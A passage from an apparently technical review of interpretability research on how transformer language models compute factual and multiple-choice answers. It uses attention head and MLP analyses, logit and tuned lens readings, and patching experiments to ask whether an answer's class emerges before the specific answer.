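Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation. One of them, L23H22, promotes words for countries, languages and ethnic groups. On the Colosseum prompt, its attention to the subject adds 0.960 to the logit of "Italy", and its attention to the relation adds 0.304. "Italy" is the top word in both contributions.

The contribution from the subject sometimes raises a whole class of answers, and the contribution from the relation sometimes favors the specific answer. Head L22H15 shows both effects on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Its attention to the subject adds 0.397 to "basketball", 0.354 to "football" and 0.336 to "soccer", a margin of only 0.043 for "basketball". Its attention to the relation adds 1.026 to "basketball" and at most 0.948 to any other sport, a margin of at least 0.078. Most of the head's margin for the correct answer therefore comes from the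 relation's position.

This is probably because the relation's tokens have already picked up information about the subject. To check, the researchers blocked all but the last of these tokens from attending to the subject and looked again at what each head wrote through its attention to the relation. In L23H22, "Italy" fell from first to 16th place on the Colosseum prompt, but "France" stayed first on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Over 18 combinations of head and prompt, the correct answer fell by an average of 167 places, or 9 without one case in which it already ranked below 22,000th. So some heads clearly receive information about the subject through the relation's tokens, but the test does not show that all of them do.

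### MLP layers

At the final position, the MLP layers also raise many members of the class. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top five words from their summed outputs are "Niger", "Burk" (the beginning of Burkina Faso), "Georgia", "Aust" and "Eston", and "France" is not in the top 50. For the capital of England, the top four are "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham" and "Belfast", and "London" is not in the top 50. The MLP layers thus have a strongly positive class term and, if anything, a negative member term for the correct answer. Their contributions to sports, countries and capitals varied little with the subject.

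Unlike the relation heads, the MLP layers mostly promote members of the class rather than its label. They also favour less common countries, while the relation heads favour England, France and Germany, so the two together probably cover more of the class than either alone. The researchers suggest that the MLP layers either build on the output of the relation heads or use the relation directly. In the first case, a relation head might write something close to "country", which a later MLP layer would turn into higher logits for particular countries. They did not test this, and for some relations the MLP outputs did have subject-dependent effects on later components, which they do not explain.

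Earlier research had already suggested that MLP layers promote groups of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split each MLP output into one vector per neuron:

$$m_N^{\ell} = \sum_j \lambda_j\, w_j$$

The vector $w_j$ is a fixed part of the model, and $\lambda_j$ is the neuron's activation on the current prompt. The neuron's class term is therefore

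$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\sigma}\,(\bar{u}_C-\bar{u}_V)\cdot w_j$$

The prompt determines the size of $\lambda_j$ and occasionally its sign, but the neuron always affects words in the same proportions.

The researchers sampled ten vectors per layer from two models: 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. They compared these with random vectors that had the same mean and spread. They asked graduate students in language processing to examine the 30 words that scored highest with each vector. The students described any pattern shared by at least four words and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). Another category, names, applied only to WikiLM.

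In WikiLM, 55.1 per cent of the top words from real vectors fitted a pattern, against 22.7 per cent of those from random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. The contrast in GPT-2 was clearer for semantic patterns, which covered 24.9 per cent of the words from real vectors and 4 per cent of those from random ones. The outputs of whole layers were harder to interpret. In GPT-2, only 11.8 per cent of their top words fitted a pattern, excluding function words and punctuation.

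These patterns are looser than answer classes. One GPT-2 vector promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", which share a topic but mix a category name and a venue with specific drinks and foods. Four related words out of 30 also leave room for many unrelated ones, and a vector that pointed mainly towards "coffee" could raise "tea" just because the two words' vectors overlap. The study shows that neurons can raise related words together, but not that they do so in response to a question that calls for a particular class. The later Pythia results come closer to showing this, because countries and cities appeared in response to matching questions, even after the researchers summed the outputs of all the MLP layers.

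Geva and colleagues also compared raising likely words with lowering unlikely ones. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when an MLP layer moved a word to the top of the ranking and it stayed there, the ten largest neuron vectors added an average of 1.3 to its score. When a word lost the top place, the ten largest added 0.1 to its score, so it fell mostly because other words' scores rose more. Similarly, a model can exclude "Rome" as an answer to a country question by raising the scores of countries without lowering those of cities.

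### Whether these contributions amount to class first, answer second

In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads supplied 24 per cent of the correct answer's mean-centred logit, MLP layers 30 per cent, subject heads 18 per cent and mixed heads 27 per cent. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. More than half of the total came from relation heads and MLP layers, which raise many members of the class without preferring the correct one.

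Chughtai and colleagues tested how much the model depends on each group by removing that group's direct contribution to the logits. Other components still received the group's output, so they had nothing to compensate for. They report the increase in loss, the penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. The table converts the losses into typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming the standard natural logarithms.

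| Relation | Full model | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 1.6% | 9% | 21% |
| has the capital city of | 24% | 9% | 1.3% | 7% | 1.1% |
| plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 1.9% |

The relation heads matter most for countries, although they do little to distinguish Italy from Spain. This would be expected if they keep the model from predicting words of the wrong kind, but the losses don't show which words gained the probability. Removing the relation heads might turn "Italy" into "Rome" or "the", which would confirm that they select the class, or into "Spain", which would mean they do something more specific. The pattern also depends on the relation. For the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads increased the loss by only 11 per cent.

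The researchers call this way of computing an answer *additive*. They claim that several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer, that these components differ in which other answers they raise, and that the answer is more reliable when the model combines them. The addition itself is not a discovery, because the logits of every transformer are a sum of contributions. They illustrate the claim with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 gets 0.5 and passes, while 8 and 9 each get −0.5 and fail. Neither part uses the other's result, so the tests can run in either order.

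Factual recall could work the same way, with a class signal and a subject signal raising "Italy" in parallel. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model first identifies the class and then uses it to find the answer. If the model did that, changing the class signal would change what it retrieved from the subject. L22H17 doesn't fit this prediction, because it writes "basketball" even when the question is about a country.

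Some evidence points to a closer connection. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts whose answers depend on the year. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and ablations showed that the heads most sensitive to the relation helped produce the correct answer. The relation therefore affects how the model retrieves information about the subject, as it did for L17H2 in Pythia. But these heads could be responding to an operation signal, such as "retrieve the employer", which would not require the model to raise the class of employers first.

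Subject and relation information do not always arrive in clearly separate stages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which studies factual recall in several languages, applied the attention-blocking method that had shown relation information arriving first in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking either the subject or the relation lowered performance most in layers 10 to 20. Blocking several layers at once is too coarse to establish the order within that range, but the overlap is consistent with the model combining the two signals as they arrive.

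### Questions with several right answers

On some questions, a model raises a whole set of answers and then lowers some of them. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct prompts such as "List three cities from China", and the models answered "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou". They also asked for songs by an artist and films with an actor, and analysed only cases where all three answers were correct. For cities, this left about 120 of 168 countries for each model.

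One study measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the logits of the subject and of all three answers just before the model gave each answer. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject's name. From the middle layers onwards, the MLP layers raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLP layers lowered the logits of the earlier answers.

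To find out what each component was responding to, the researchers then blocked the final token from attending to the earlier answers. The resulting changes showed that the MLP layers used those answers both to suppress repeats and to promote new answers. So having "Beijing" in the list helps the model produce "Shanghai" and also keeps it from repeating "Beijing".

The researchers followed only the three answers that the model was about to give, so this may not be a case of a model narrowing a class down to one member, although it looks like one. All three answers are Chinese cities, so the set already reflects both the subject and the relation. Showing a class term for cities would also require the logits of places such as Lyon and Madrid. If those rose along with Shanghai's, the MLP layers would be raising cities in general, and if they didn't, the layers would be retrieving facts about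 China. The later suppression removes repetitions, which is different from choosing Shanghai over Lyon.

In an appendix, Yan and Jia examine whether separate heads promote and suppress words. They counted a head as promoting a word if its contribution was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and as suppressing it if the contribution was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted one of the words also tended to suppress one often, so they suggest that the two tasks may not be independent. The overlap may partly reflect the size of the heads' outputs, since a head that writes large vectors will cross both thresholds more often.

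### How far the roles carry over to other models

Chughtai and colleagues repeated their analysis of sports and countries on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found subject, relation and mixed heads in all three. Later papers have adopted these categories, including *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which uses them to study how a model's circuits change as it learns new facts. But the four models Chughtai and colleagues tested are relatively old, and two of them belong to the same family.

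In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that the relative influence of attention and MLP layers on factual recall varies between models. They used 100 facts that each model recalled correctly, added noise to the subject, restored the original output of one component at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. At the subject's last token, early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention layers were also highly influential.

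A second test seemed to contradict this. After restoring the subject's state, the researchers put back the noisy output of the most influential attention layer. In the Qwen model, this removed only 8 per cent of the recovered effect, compared with 84 per cent for the most influential MLP layer. They think information can bypass a single attention layer, so they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the top 50 words at the subject's position were still related to the subject. Blocking early attention layers in the Qwen and DeepSeek models substantially reduced this number.

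The differences did not follow the model families exactly. LLaMA-3.2-3B relied on early attention, although two other LLaMA models relied on early MLP layers, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared the models' MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern. The pattern also remained when they restricted the test to single-token subjects.

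All of these measurements concern how a model gathers information about the subject, so they do not show which components raise an answer class at the final position. But they make it risky to assume that the roles found in Pythia apply to Qwen. Checking would require measuring the class terms of Qwen's heads and MLP layers on country and sports prompts, with enough different subjects to see which contributions stay the same across them.

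## Whether the class appears in earlier layers than the answer

*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 post, has the example that looks most like a class followed by its answer. It applies the logit lens at the last word of "The capital of Germany is", in a model with layers numbered 0 to 31.

| Layer | What the logit lens favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | "nt", as in "isn't" |
| 11 | "Metropol" and "град", which both mean "city" |
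| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | The first signs of "Berlin" |
| 20 to 24 | "Berlin", rising from under 1 to 96 per cent |
| 24 to 31 | Still "Berlin", but less strongly as continuations such as "the" and "home" gain |

The two words for "city" appear eight layers before "Berlin", which is consistent with the model determining the class before the answer. But both words are labels for the class and are close in meaning to "capital", which is in the prompt, so the lens may only be showing a translation of that word. The post gives no ranks for "Paris" or "Madrid" at layer 11, so it is unclear whether the members of the class had risen along with the label.

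A single prompt can show that this order is possible, but not how common it is or what causes it. A useful control would be "The capital of Germany has a population of", which mentions a capital but whose answer is a number. If "Metropol" appeared there too, it would reflect the prompt's topic rather than the answer's class.

The post also describes a small intervention that added the attention output from the text "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at one layer at a time. With the output added at layer 14, the model named Paris as the capital of Germany. With it added at layer 13, the model wrote that the capital was the most popular city in the world. Both continuations describe a city. This could be because the model had already determined the kind of answer, or because later layers used the word "capital" again, since it was still in the prompt.

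*HyperLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a question about the world's most popular neural network architecture. In Llama-3-8B, its lens finds "CNN", "RNN" and "LSTM", all types of network, well before the last layer. The paper concludes that the model narrows its search from abstract intentions to concrete things, though it calls the evidence qualitative. These words belong to the answer class, so they are more informative than "Metropol". However, these three could just be the model's leading candidates, and the example doesn't show that other architectures rose with them.

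### When the subject surfaces before the answer

The top-ranked word in earlier layers can look like the answer's class without being one. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the logit lens to questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?", each preceded by one solved example. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, none of the relevant words ranks highly in the first several layers. "Poland", the country named in the question, then becomes the top word. At layer 19, the MLP output abruptly replaces it with "Warsaw", which stays on top for the remaining layers.

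They call these stages argument formation, function application and saturation. The terms treat the question as a function, get_capital(x), whose argument is Poland. When they plotted the ranks of the country and the capital across layers, the two lines crossed in an X. The pattern appeared across tasks and in most of the models they tested, which ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. The switch typically came about two-thirds of the way through the network.

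The lens's top token switches directly from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Because "Poland" is the subject of the question and the answer class is capitals, its appearance before "Warsaw" doesn't show that the model represented "some city" first. Other cities might have risen in between without reaching the top, but the analysis tracked only "Poland" and "Warsaw".

The MLP output at layer 19 may nevertheless contain a class signal. Merullo and colleagues took MLP outputs from a question about a capital city and inserted them while the model processed a nonsense text that repeated "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the top prediction, although the text contained no question about capitals. Across world capitals, the correct city moved from about 10th to about 3rd place on average and ranked first in 21.3 per cent of cases.

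One explanation is that the inserted output raises the logits of all capitals, while the existing state already gives higher logits to words related to China. The table uses invented logits to show how this could work, and leaves out normalisation.

| Word | State representing China | Added by the inserted output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Beijing | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Warsaw | 1 | 4 | 5 |
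| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inserted output doesn't need to contain anything about Beijing, because it raises the logit of "Warsaw" as much as that of "Beijing". This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, except that here the subject comes first and the class signal arrives with the answer. The insertion had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, but it sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. These errors offer some support, since they could occur if the output raised the logits of cities in general and the model only weakly associated Armenia with Yerevan. The researchers did not report how the other cities' logits changed, so this explanation remains untested. They also had to replace the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 to get good results.

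The mechanism also seems to be limited to one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and was not found for relations in which several subjects share an answer. Many countries share a language, so the same stages may not occur for "People in France speak".

### Gathering the options before choosing one

Multiple-choice questions are better for testing whether a class appears before its member, because the prompt lists the whole class. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) asked four models to answer questions from MMLU, a test with options A to D, and to label reviews as positive or negative. They put four solved examples before each question. They used the tuned lens to track the average rank of each option through the layers.

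The valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers determined the order among them. In Pythia-6.9B, the top letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. The class appeared before the answer, as the class-first account predicts. This makes sense for the lettered questions, because the solved examples show that the next word will be one of four letters, so the model can identify the class without understanding the question.

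The tuned lens could exaggerate the effect, since its training pushes early readings towards the final output. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They took the internal state at the answer position of a review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still produced a letter from A to D when they did this at early layers, but produced "positive" or "negative" when they did it at later ones. The switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other word.

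This is good evidence that the inserted state determines the kind of answer from the middle layers onwards, but weaker evidence that the class appears before the specific answer. A state that already contained the answer "negative" would also make the model produce a review label, and the experiment counted both labels together. A follow-up could insert states from negative reviews and check which label appears. If the middle layers carry only the class, the model should produce a label that doesn't depend on the review, probably its default of "positive". The review's own label should appear only when the inserted state comes from a later layer.

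*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's state can contain its choice of answer before the logit lens shows a preference for a letter. The researchers reordered the options so that the right answer moved to a different letter, then patched the last position's state from one version into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and they traced most of this effect to a single attention head. In the logit lens, however, the predicted letter rose most at layers 26 and 29.

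The rise combined class and member signals. The MLP outputs raised all four letters without separating them, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the right letter and the others. The model had already encoded the choice by layer 24, so a lens reading could misleadingly suggest that it gathers the letters first and then chooses one. The patching can't show whether a class signal came earlier still, because both prompts used the same letters.

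The class is easier to see when the option letters are changed. When the options were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched to the right letters at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, switched at layer 23. Patching results agreed with the lens in Olmo, where states from prompts with unusual letters decisively promoted those letters only from layer 29 onwards.

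In these cases, the wrong class appears before the answer. When the labels were the numerals 1 to 4, the probability of A to D stayed negligible, so the models don't start with the usual letters on every multiple-choice question. Layer 29 was also important when the researchers patched between prompts with letters and prompts with numerals. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. The model would then choose the second option, for example, before choosing whether to write "B", "Z" or "2", which is the reverse of choosing a class and then a member.

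Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, measured when a model's choice among the option letters stabilises. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They used the logit lens to rank the four letters at each layer, then found the layer where the rank of the model's eventual answer improved most. In Qwen3-4B, this was layer 25 of 36 on every dataset. On everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose at that layer from 26 per cent, about the level of chance, to 87 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same questions rose from 24 to 63 per cent at layer 18 of 32, and reached 80 per cent by the final layer.

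Every model has such a layer by definition, since one layer must have the largest improvement. The size of the jump is therefore more informative than its existence, and it varies. Mistral's accuracy had already reached 45 per cent before its jump on the everyday reasoning questions, and on a graduate-level test it rose only from 27 to 33 per cent. The ranking also covers only the four letters, so it can't show when they overtook the rest of the vocabulary.

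*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) also conflicts with the idea that a model fixes a shortlist and then chooses from it. In GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked word tends to become fixed first, the second-ranked word at a later layer, and so on down the ranking. The paper finds the same order in models for images and speech. The runners-up therefore keep changing after the top word is fixed, whereas a model choosing from a complete shortlist should fix the shortlist first. However, these results come from predictions in general, and the runners-up could be replacing one another within a single class.

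### Measuring a class and its members at every layer

Researchers can use questions about family relations to track both the whole answer class and the right answer outside multiple choice. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short stories about families. In one, Michael's son is John, John's sister is Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with "daughter". The answer class contains 14 words, including "mother" and "niece", and each story links 2 to 10 relations.

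At each layer $\ell$, the researchers used the logit lens to calculate the total probability of the class $\mathcal{F}$:

$$p_\ell^{\text{fam}} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{F}} \tilde p_\ell(w)$$

They also checked whether the right relation ranked first in the whole vocabulary and whether it ranked first among the 14 relations. A rise shared by the whole class does not affect the ranking among the 14.

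In every model, family words had a very high total probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers onward. This was true even of the smaller models, which often got the relation wrong, so they could produce the right kind of word without the right answer. But a total of 90 per cent could mean that 14 relations share the probability or that "son" has nearly all of it. A model that mistakenly gives "son" nearly all the probability isn't representing the class in general.

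The spread of the probability within the class would distinguish these cases. Entropy measures how even that spread is, and it would be $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits, if all 14 relations were equally likely. A class-first computation should have a layer where $p_\ell^{\text{fam}}$ is high and this entropy is still close to 3.8 bits. Curth and colleagues report that the entropy of the lens's distribution falls across the layers where family words are readable and rises again near the end. The fall is consistent with a narrowing set of candidates, but it doesn't show that the model ever favoured all the relations about equally.

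Stories with longer chains offer some evidence against a separate class stage. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the total probability of family words began to rise several layers later for long chains than for short ones. The words just before the answer show that it should be a family relation whatever the chain's length, so if the model set the class from those words alone, the rise should start at about the same layer. The delay suggests that much of the rise comes from working out the particular relation, but longer stories also contain more names and facts, which could delay the rise for other reasons.

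The stories repeat many members of the class, including "son" and "sister" in the example, so copying could raise those words too. The prompt "People in France speak" avoids this problem because it contains neither the class label nor the name of any language.

### The order of words in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces several sequences that go from general words to specific ones, but few show an answer's class before the answer. In the citrus task from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "lemon" sometimes appeared with "orange" near the top, and "fruit" appeared at intermediate layers. There was no clear stage where "fruit" appeared without the names of specific fruits.

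In the sequence for 3² − 2, "arithmetic" names the task, and "nine" and "seven" both belong to the answer class, so neither step goes from a class to one of its members. When the model counted the characters in a line, "lines" and "length" came before "forty". "Length" names the quantity requested, but it could equally describe the operation of measuring the line.

A longer calculation comes closer to a class signal. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute 21, 42 and 49. The researchers tracked these numbers across the network's layers, which they numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. None appeared in roughly the first third. All three then rose together until about layer 71, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached it about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that these depths mattered for each step.

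The three numbers would be expected to climb together if the model first promoted numbers in general. But all three are relevant to the calculation, so the model could also have been processing them in parallel. Tracking an unrelated number such as 35 would help distinguish these explanations, because if it climbed too, the early rise would be at least partly a class signal.

The model also uses some intermediate words before it has the answer. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", and replacing its vector with the one for "ant" changes the output from 8 to 6. When the researchers swapped intermediate words and answers at different depths, the intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. This is strong evidence for an order of steps, but "spider" is the argument of the next step, like "Poland" in the capital-city question,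 rather than the answer class, which is numbers.

Abstract words appear in the lens mainly between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. In this band, the top word often stays the same across neighbouring positions in the text. In the last few layers, the lens becomes much better at predicting the next word, and those predictions replace the more persistent words. During the citrus task, for example, the lens switched to "edly", the ending of "crookedly", although the model had been told to keep thinking about fruit.

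The lens itself partly causes the change from class to answer. Its average includes effects on later words, but near the end of the network its matrix approaches the identity, so it becomes the logit lens. A label such as "language" is therefore more likely to appear in the middle layers, and "French" in the last ones, even if the state contains both at both depths. The variant that leaves out later positions would make readings from different layers easier to compare.

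The lens readings are noisy in the first third of the layers, so a class signal might be there in a form that the lens can't detect. One experiment without the lens suggests that the start of the middle band is a real transition. The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the state reflected the proportions of the mixture fairly smoothly. From around layer 38, it was close to one country or the other. The experiment shows when the state comes to represent one reading of an ambiguous input, but it did not test whether the state represented "some country" before that.

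### Why a class is easier to detect than a member

A class may be reliably detectable several layers before the answer even if the two are equally strong, because there are fewer classes than answers to choose between. Random guessing among four classes, such as languages, capitals, sports and currencies, is right 25 per cent of the time, while randomly guessing one language from a list of 50 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

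Suppose that, at some layer, the right option's score is one standard deviation higher on average than the other scores, and that all the scores vary independently with a normal distribution. The right option then scores highest 55 per cent of the time among 4 classes but only 13 per cent of the time among 50 members. If researchers count information as having "appeared" once accuracy passes 50 per cent, the class has appeared at this layer and the member hasn't, even though the two signals are equally strong. The member signal would have to be more than twice as strong to reach 50 per cent.

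*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of such a gap. It compares steps instead of layers, because diffusion language models turn masked or noisy text into finished text over several steps. Between the start and end of this process, probe accuracy rose from 57.9 to 60.2 per cent for a word's part of speech, from 59.8 to 62.3 per cent for its broad category of meaning, and from 13.4 to 15.5 per cent for the exact word.

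The paper describes this as coarse information coming before the exact word. But all three kinds of information were already partly available at the start, and each improved by only about two percentage points. The results show that the broad labels are easier to recover at every step, but not that they become available earlier.

The number of options matters less when accuracy rises sharply at one layer, because accuracy then passes most thresholds at that layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen and Llama questions with three, four and five options. Before the jump, accuracy was usually close to chance, so it fell as the number of options grew, but the jump stayed at layer 25 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. However, three to five options is a small range, and the difference between 4 and 50 options would matter much more if accuracy rose gradually.

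Sometimes the comparison is instead biased towards finding the member in an earlier layer than the class. In the family stories, a random word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be a relation only 0.03 per cent of the time, but a random guess among the 14 relations would be right about 7 per cent of the time. Accuracy within the class can therefore rise above zero at a layer where the class as a whole still has almost no probability.

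### A test that gives both the same chance

A fair test could compare two words at a time and use the same prompts for both measurements. Take France and Germany as subjects, and language and capital as relations. Let $z_\ell(w \mid s, r)$ be the lens's logit for word $w$ at layer $\ell$, on the prompt with subject $s$ and relation $r$. To measure the class, ask whether a request for a language favours "German" over "Berlin" when the subject is France:

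$$\begin{aligned} K_\ell ={}& \big[z_\ell(\text{German}\mid\text{France, language})-z_\ell(\text{Berlin}\mid\text{France, language})\big]\\ &-\big[z_\ell(\text{German}\mid\text{France, capital})-z_\ell(\text{Berlin}\mid\text{France, capital})\big] \end{aligned}$$

Neither word is the right answer to either prompt, so $K_\ell$ measures the kind of answer that the model favours. To measure the member, ask whether changing the subject shifts the preference between "French" and "German":

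$$\begin{aligned} M_\ell ={}& \big[z_\ell(\text{French}\mid\text{France, language})-z_\ell(\text{German}\mid\text{France, language})\big]\\ &-\big[z_\ell(\text{French}\mid\text{Germany, language})-z_\ell(\text{German}\mid\text{Germany, language})\big] \end{aligned}$$

Each measure uses four logits from two prompts. If the layer contains no relevant information, each measure should be positive about half the time across many pairs of countries. A fixed preference for a word cancels out because the word's logit is added once and subtracted once. A probe could use the same pairs, with equal numbers of training examples for the two distinctions.

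Overlapping word vectors still need correction. Suppose the model writes only the answer's vector, with strength $k$. If words in the same class overlap by $r$ and words in different classes by $t$, then

$$K_\ell = 2k(r-t), \qquad M_\ell = 2k(1-r)$$

With the earlier values of $r = 0.6$ and $t = 0.1$, $K_\ell$ is $k$ and $M_\ell$ is $0.8k$, so the ratio of $K_\ell$ to $M_\ell$ would be 1.25 at every layer. The class would seem slightly stronger even though the model had written no separate signal for it. A ratio of 5 at layer 12 that fell towards 1.25 by layer 20 would be evidence for an early class signal. Researchers would need to calculate the expected ratio from the real overlaps for the lens they use.

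A fixed threshold can also make a stronger signal look like an earlier one. Suppose both signals start at layer 10, but $K_\ell$ grows by 0.4 per layer and $M_\ell$ by 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the class appears at layer 13 and the member at layer 15. Yet both reach half of their layer-20 values at layer 15. Comparing the full curves, or the layers where each reaches half its final value, would avoid this mistake.

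### Early guesses based on word frequency

Some words rank highly in early layers because they are common, whatever the prompt. Gupta and colleagues divided each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia and applied the tuned lens to passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75 per cent of the time, but only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. About 80 per cent of these early top-ranked tokens had changed by the last layer.

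They describe the early choices as statistical guesses. Without information about the context, a common word such as "the" is the best prediction, since the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. The tuned lens might produce this result on its own, because its training rewards it for predicting common words when a state contains little information. To test this, they trained versions of the lens that gave much less weight to frequent words. The most frequent token still dominated the early readings when they reduced its updates by a factor of 1,000. That makes a training artefact less likely, but it doesn't show that the model uses such guesses in later layers.

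Frequency can make one kind of word seem to come before another. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, predicted determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Answer length also affects the layer. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token factual answers first appeared around layer 15, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. A class of common, short names could therefore become visible earlier than a class of rare, long ones for reasons unrelated to the question.

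A prediction based on frequency stays much the same when the relation changes from language to capital, whereas a class signal should switch from languages to cities. The early preference for A to D falls between these cases. It depends on context, since it nearly vanishes when the options are labelled with numerals, but it doesn't yet match the letters in the prompt. It seems to reflect how multiple-choice questions usually look, and Olmo and Qwen correct it only in their later layers.

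## The language of the answer as a class

French can be the answer to a prompt, as in "People in France speak", where the answer class is languages. It can also be the language that the answer has to be in. When a prompt asks for the French word for "flower", the right answer is "fleur" and the answer class is French words.

Translation prompts are well suited to testing whether the class comes first, because most everyday concepts have a word in every language. Researchers can change the class, which here is the language, while keeping the concept, as in "flower", "fleur" and the Chinese 花. They can also change the concept within one language, as in "fleur" and "livre" (book), and look for the layers at which each change takes effect.

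### English words appear before Chinese ones

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether Llama-2 passes through English when neither the prompt nor the answer contains any. They studied all three sizes of the model, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. English makes up 89.7 per cent of the training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent, which is still about 2.6 billion tokens.

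In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and leaves its translation blank. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word of a Chinese sentence, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens. In a third task, the model only has to repeat a word.

Assigning tokens to languages is hard because a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. The researchers therefore chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They took the lens's probability for the correct Chinese word as the probability of Chinese, and its probability for the English translation as the probability of English. For German, French and Russian, they dropped words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents.

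In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese words, such as 花, nor their English equivalents, such as "flower", had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. From about the middle layer, the probability of the English words rose sharply and later declined, while that of the Chinese words grew slowly and then jumped in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. In the repetition task, the Chinese words rose alongside the English ones. For the other languages, English still rose first, even though the model only had to copy. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may be the reason, since only 13 to 55 per cent of the words in those languages were single tokens.

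They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, here Chinese, and so would tend to remove the English stage they were looking for.

Their measure follows only one word in each language, so a rise in 花 doesn't show that Chinese words in general have risen. A two-dimensional map of the largest model's states and output words hints that they have. English and Chinese words formed separate clusters on the map, and the states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

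### A shared concept space or a translation through English

Wendler and colleagues think that the middle layers represent the concept in a space that all languages share, and that English words lie closest to it because English dominates the training text. They prefer this to the simplest explanation, which is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, but both could produce the same readings.

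| Word | Logit when the state holds the concept | Added to every Chinese word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 花 (flower) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| book | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 书 (book) | 1 | 8 | 9 |

If these were the only words in the vocabulary, "flower" would start with 98 per cent of the probability. After the model adds 8 to the logit of every Chinese word, 花 would have 98 per cent. The model raises the logits of the whole class rather than translating "flower", and the concept already in the state determines which member of the class becomes most probable.

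A real model might instead raise only 花 in its last layers. Wendler and colleagues' probabilities would look the same in both cases, but checking whether 书 also overtakes "book" would distinguish the two cases.

Their main evidence for the shared space is a measure of how far a state points towards output words at all, which they call token energy. For a state $h$ and unembedding vectors $u_v$, it is

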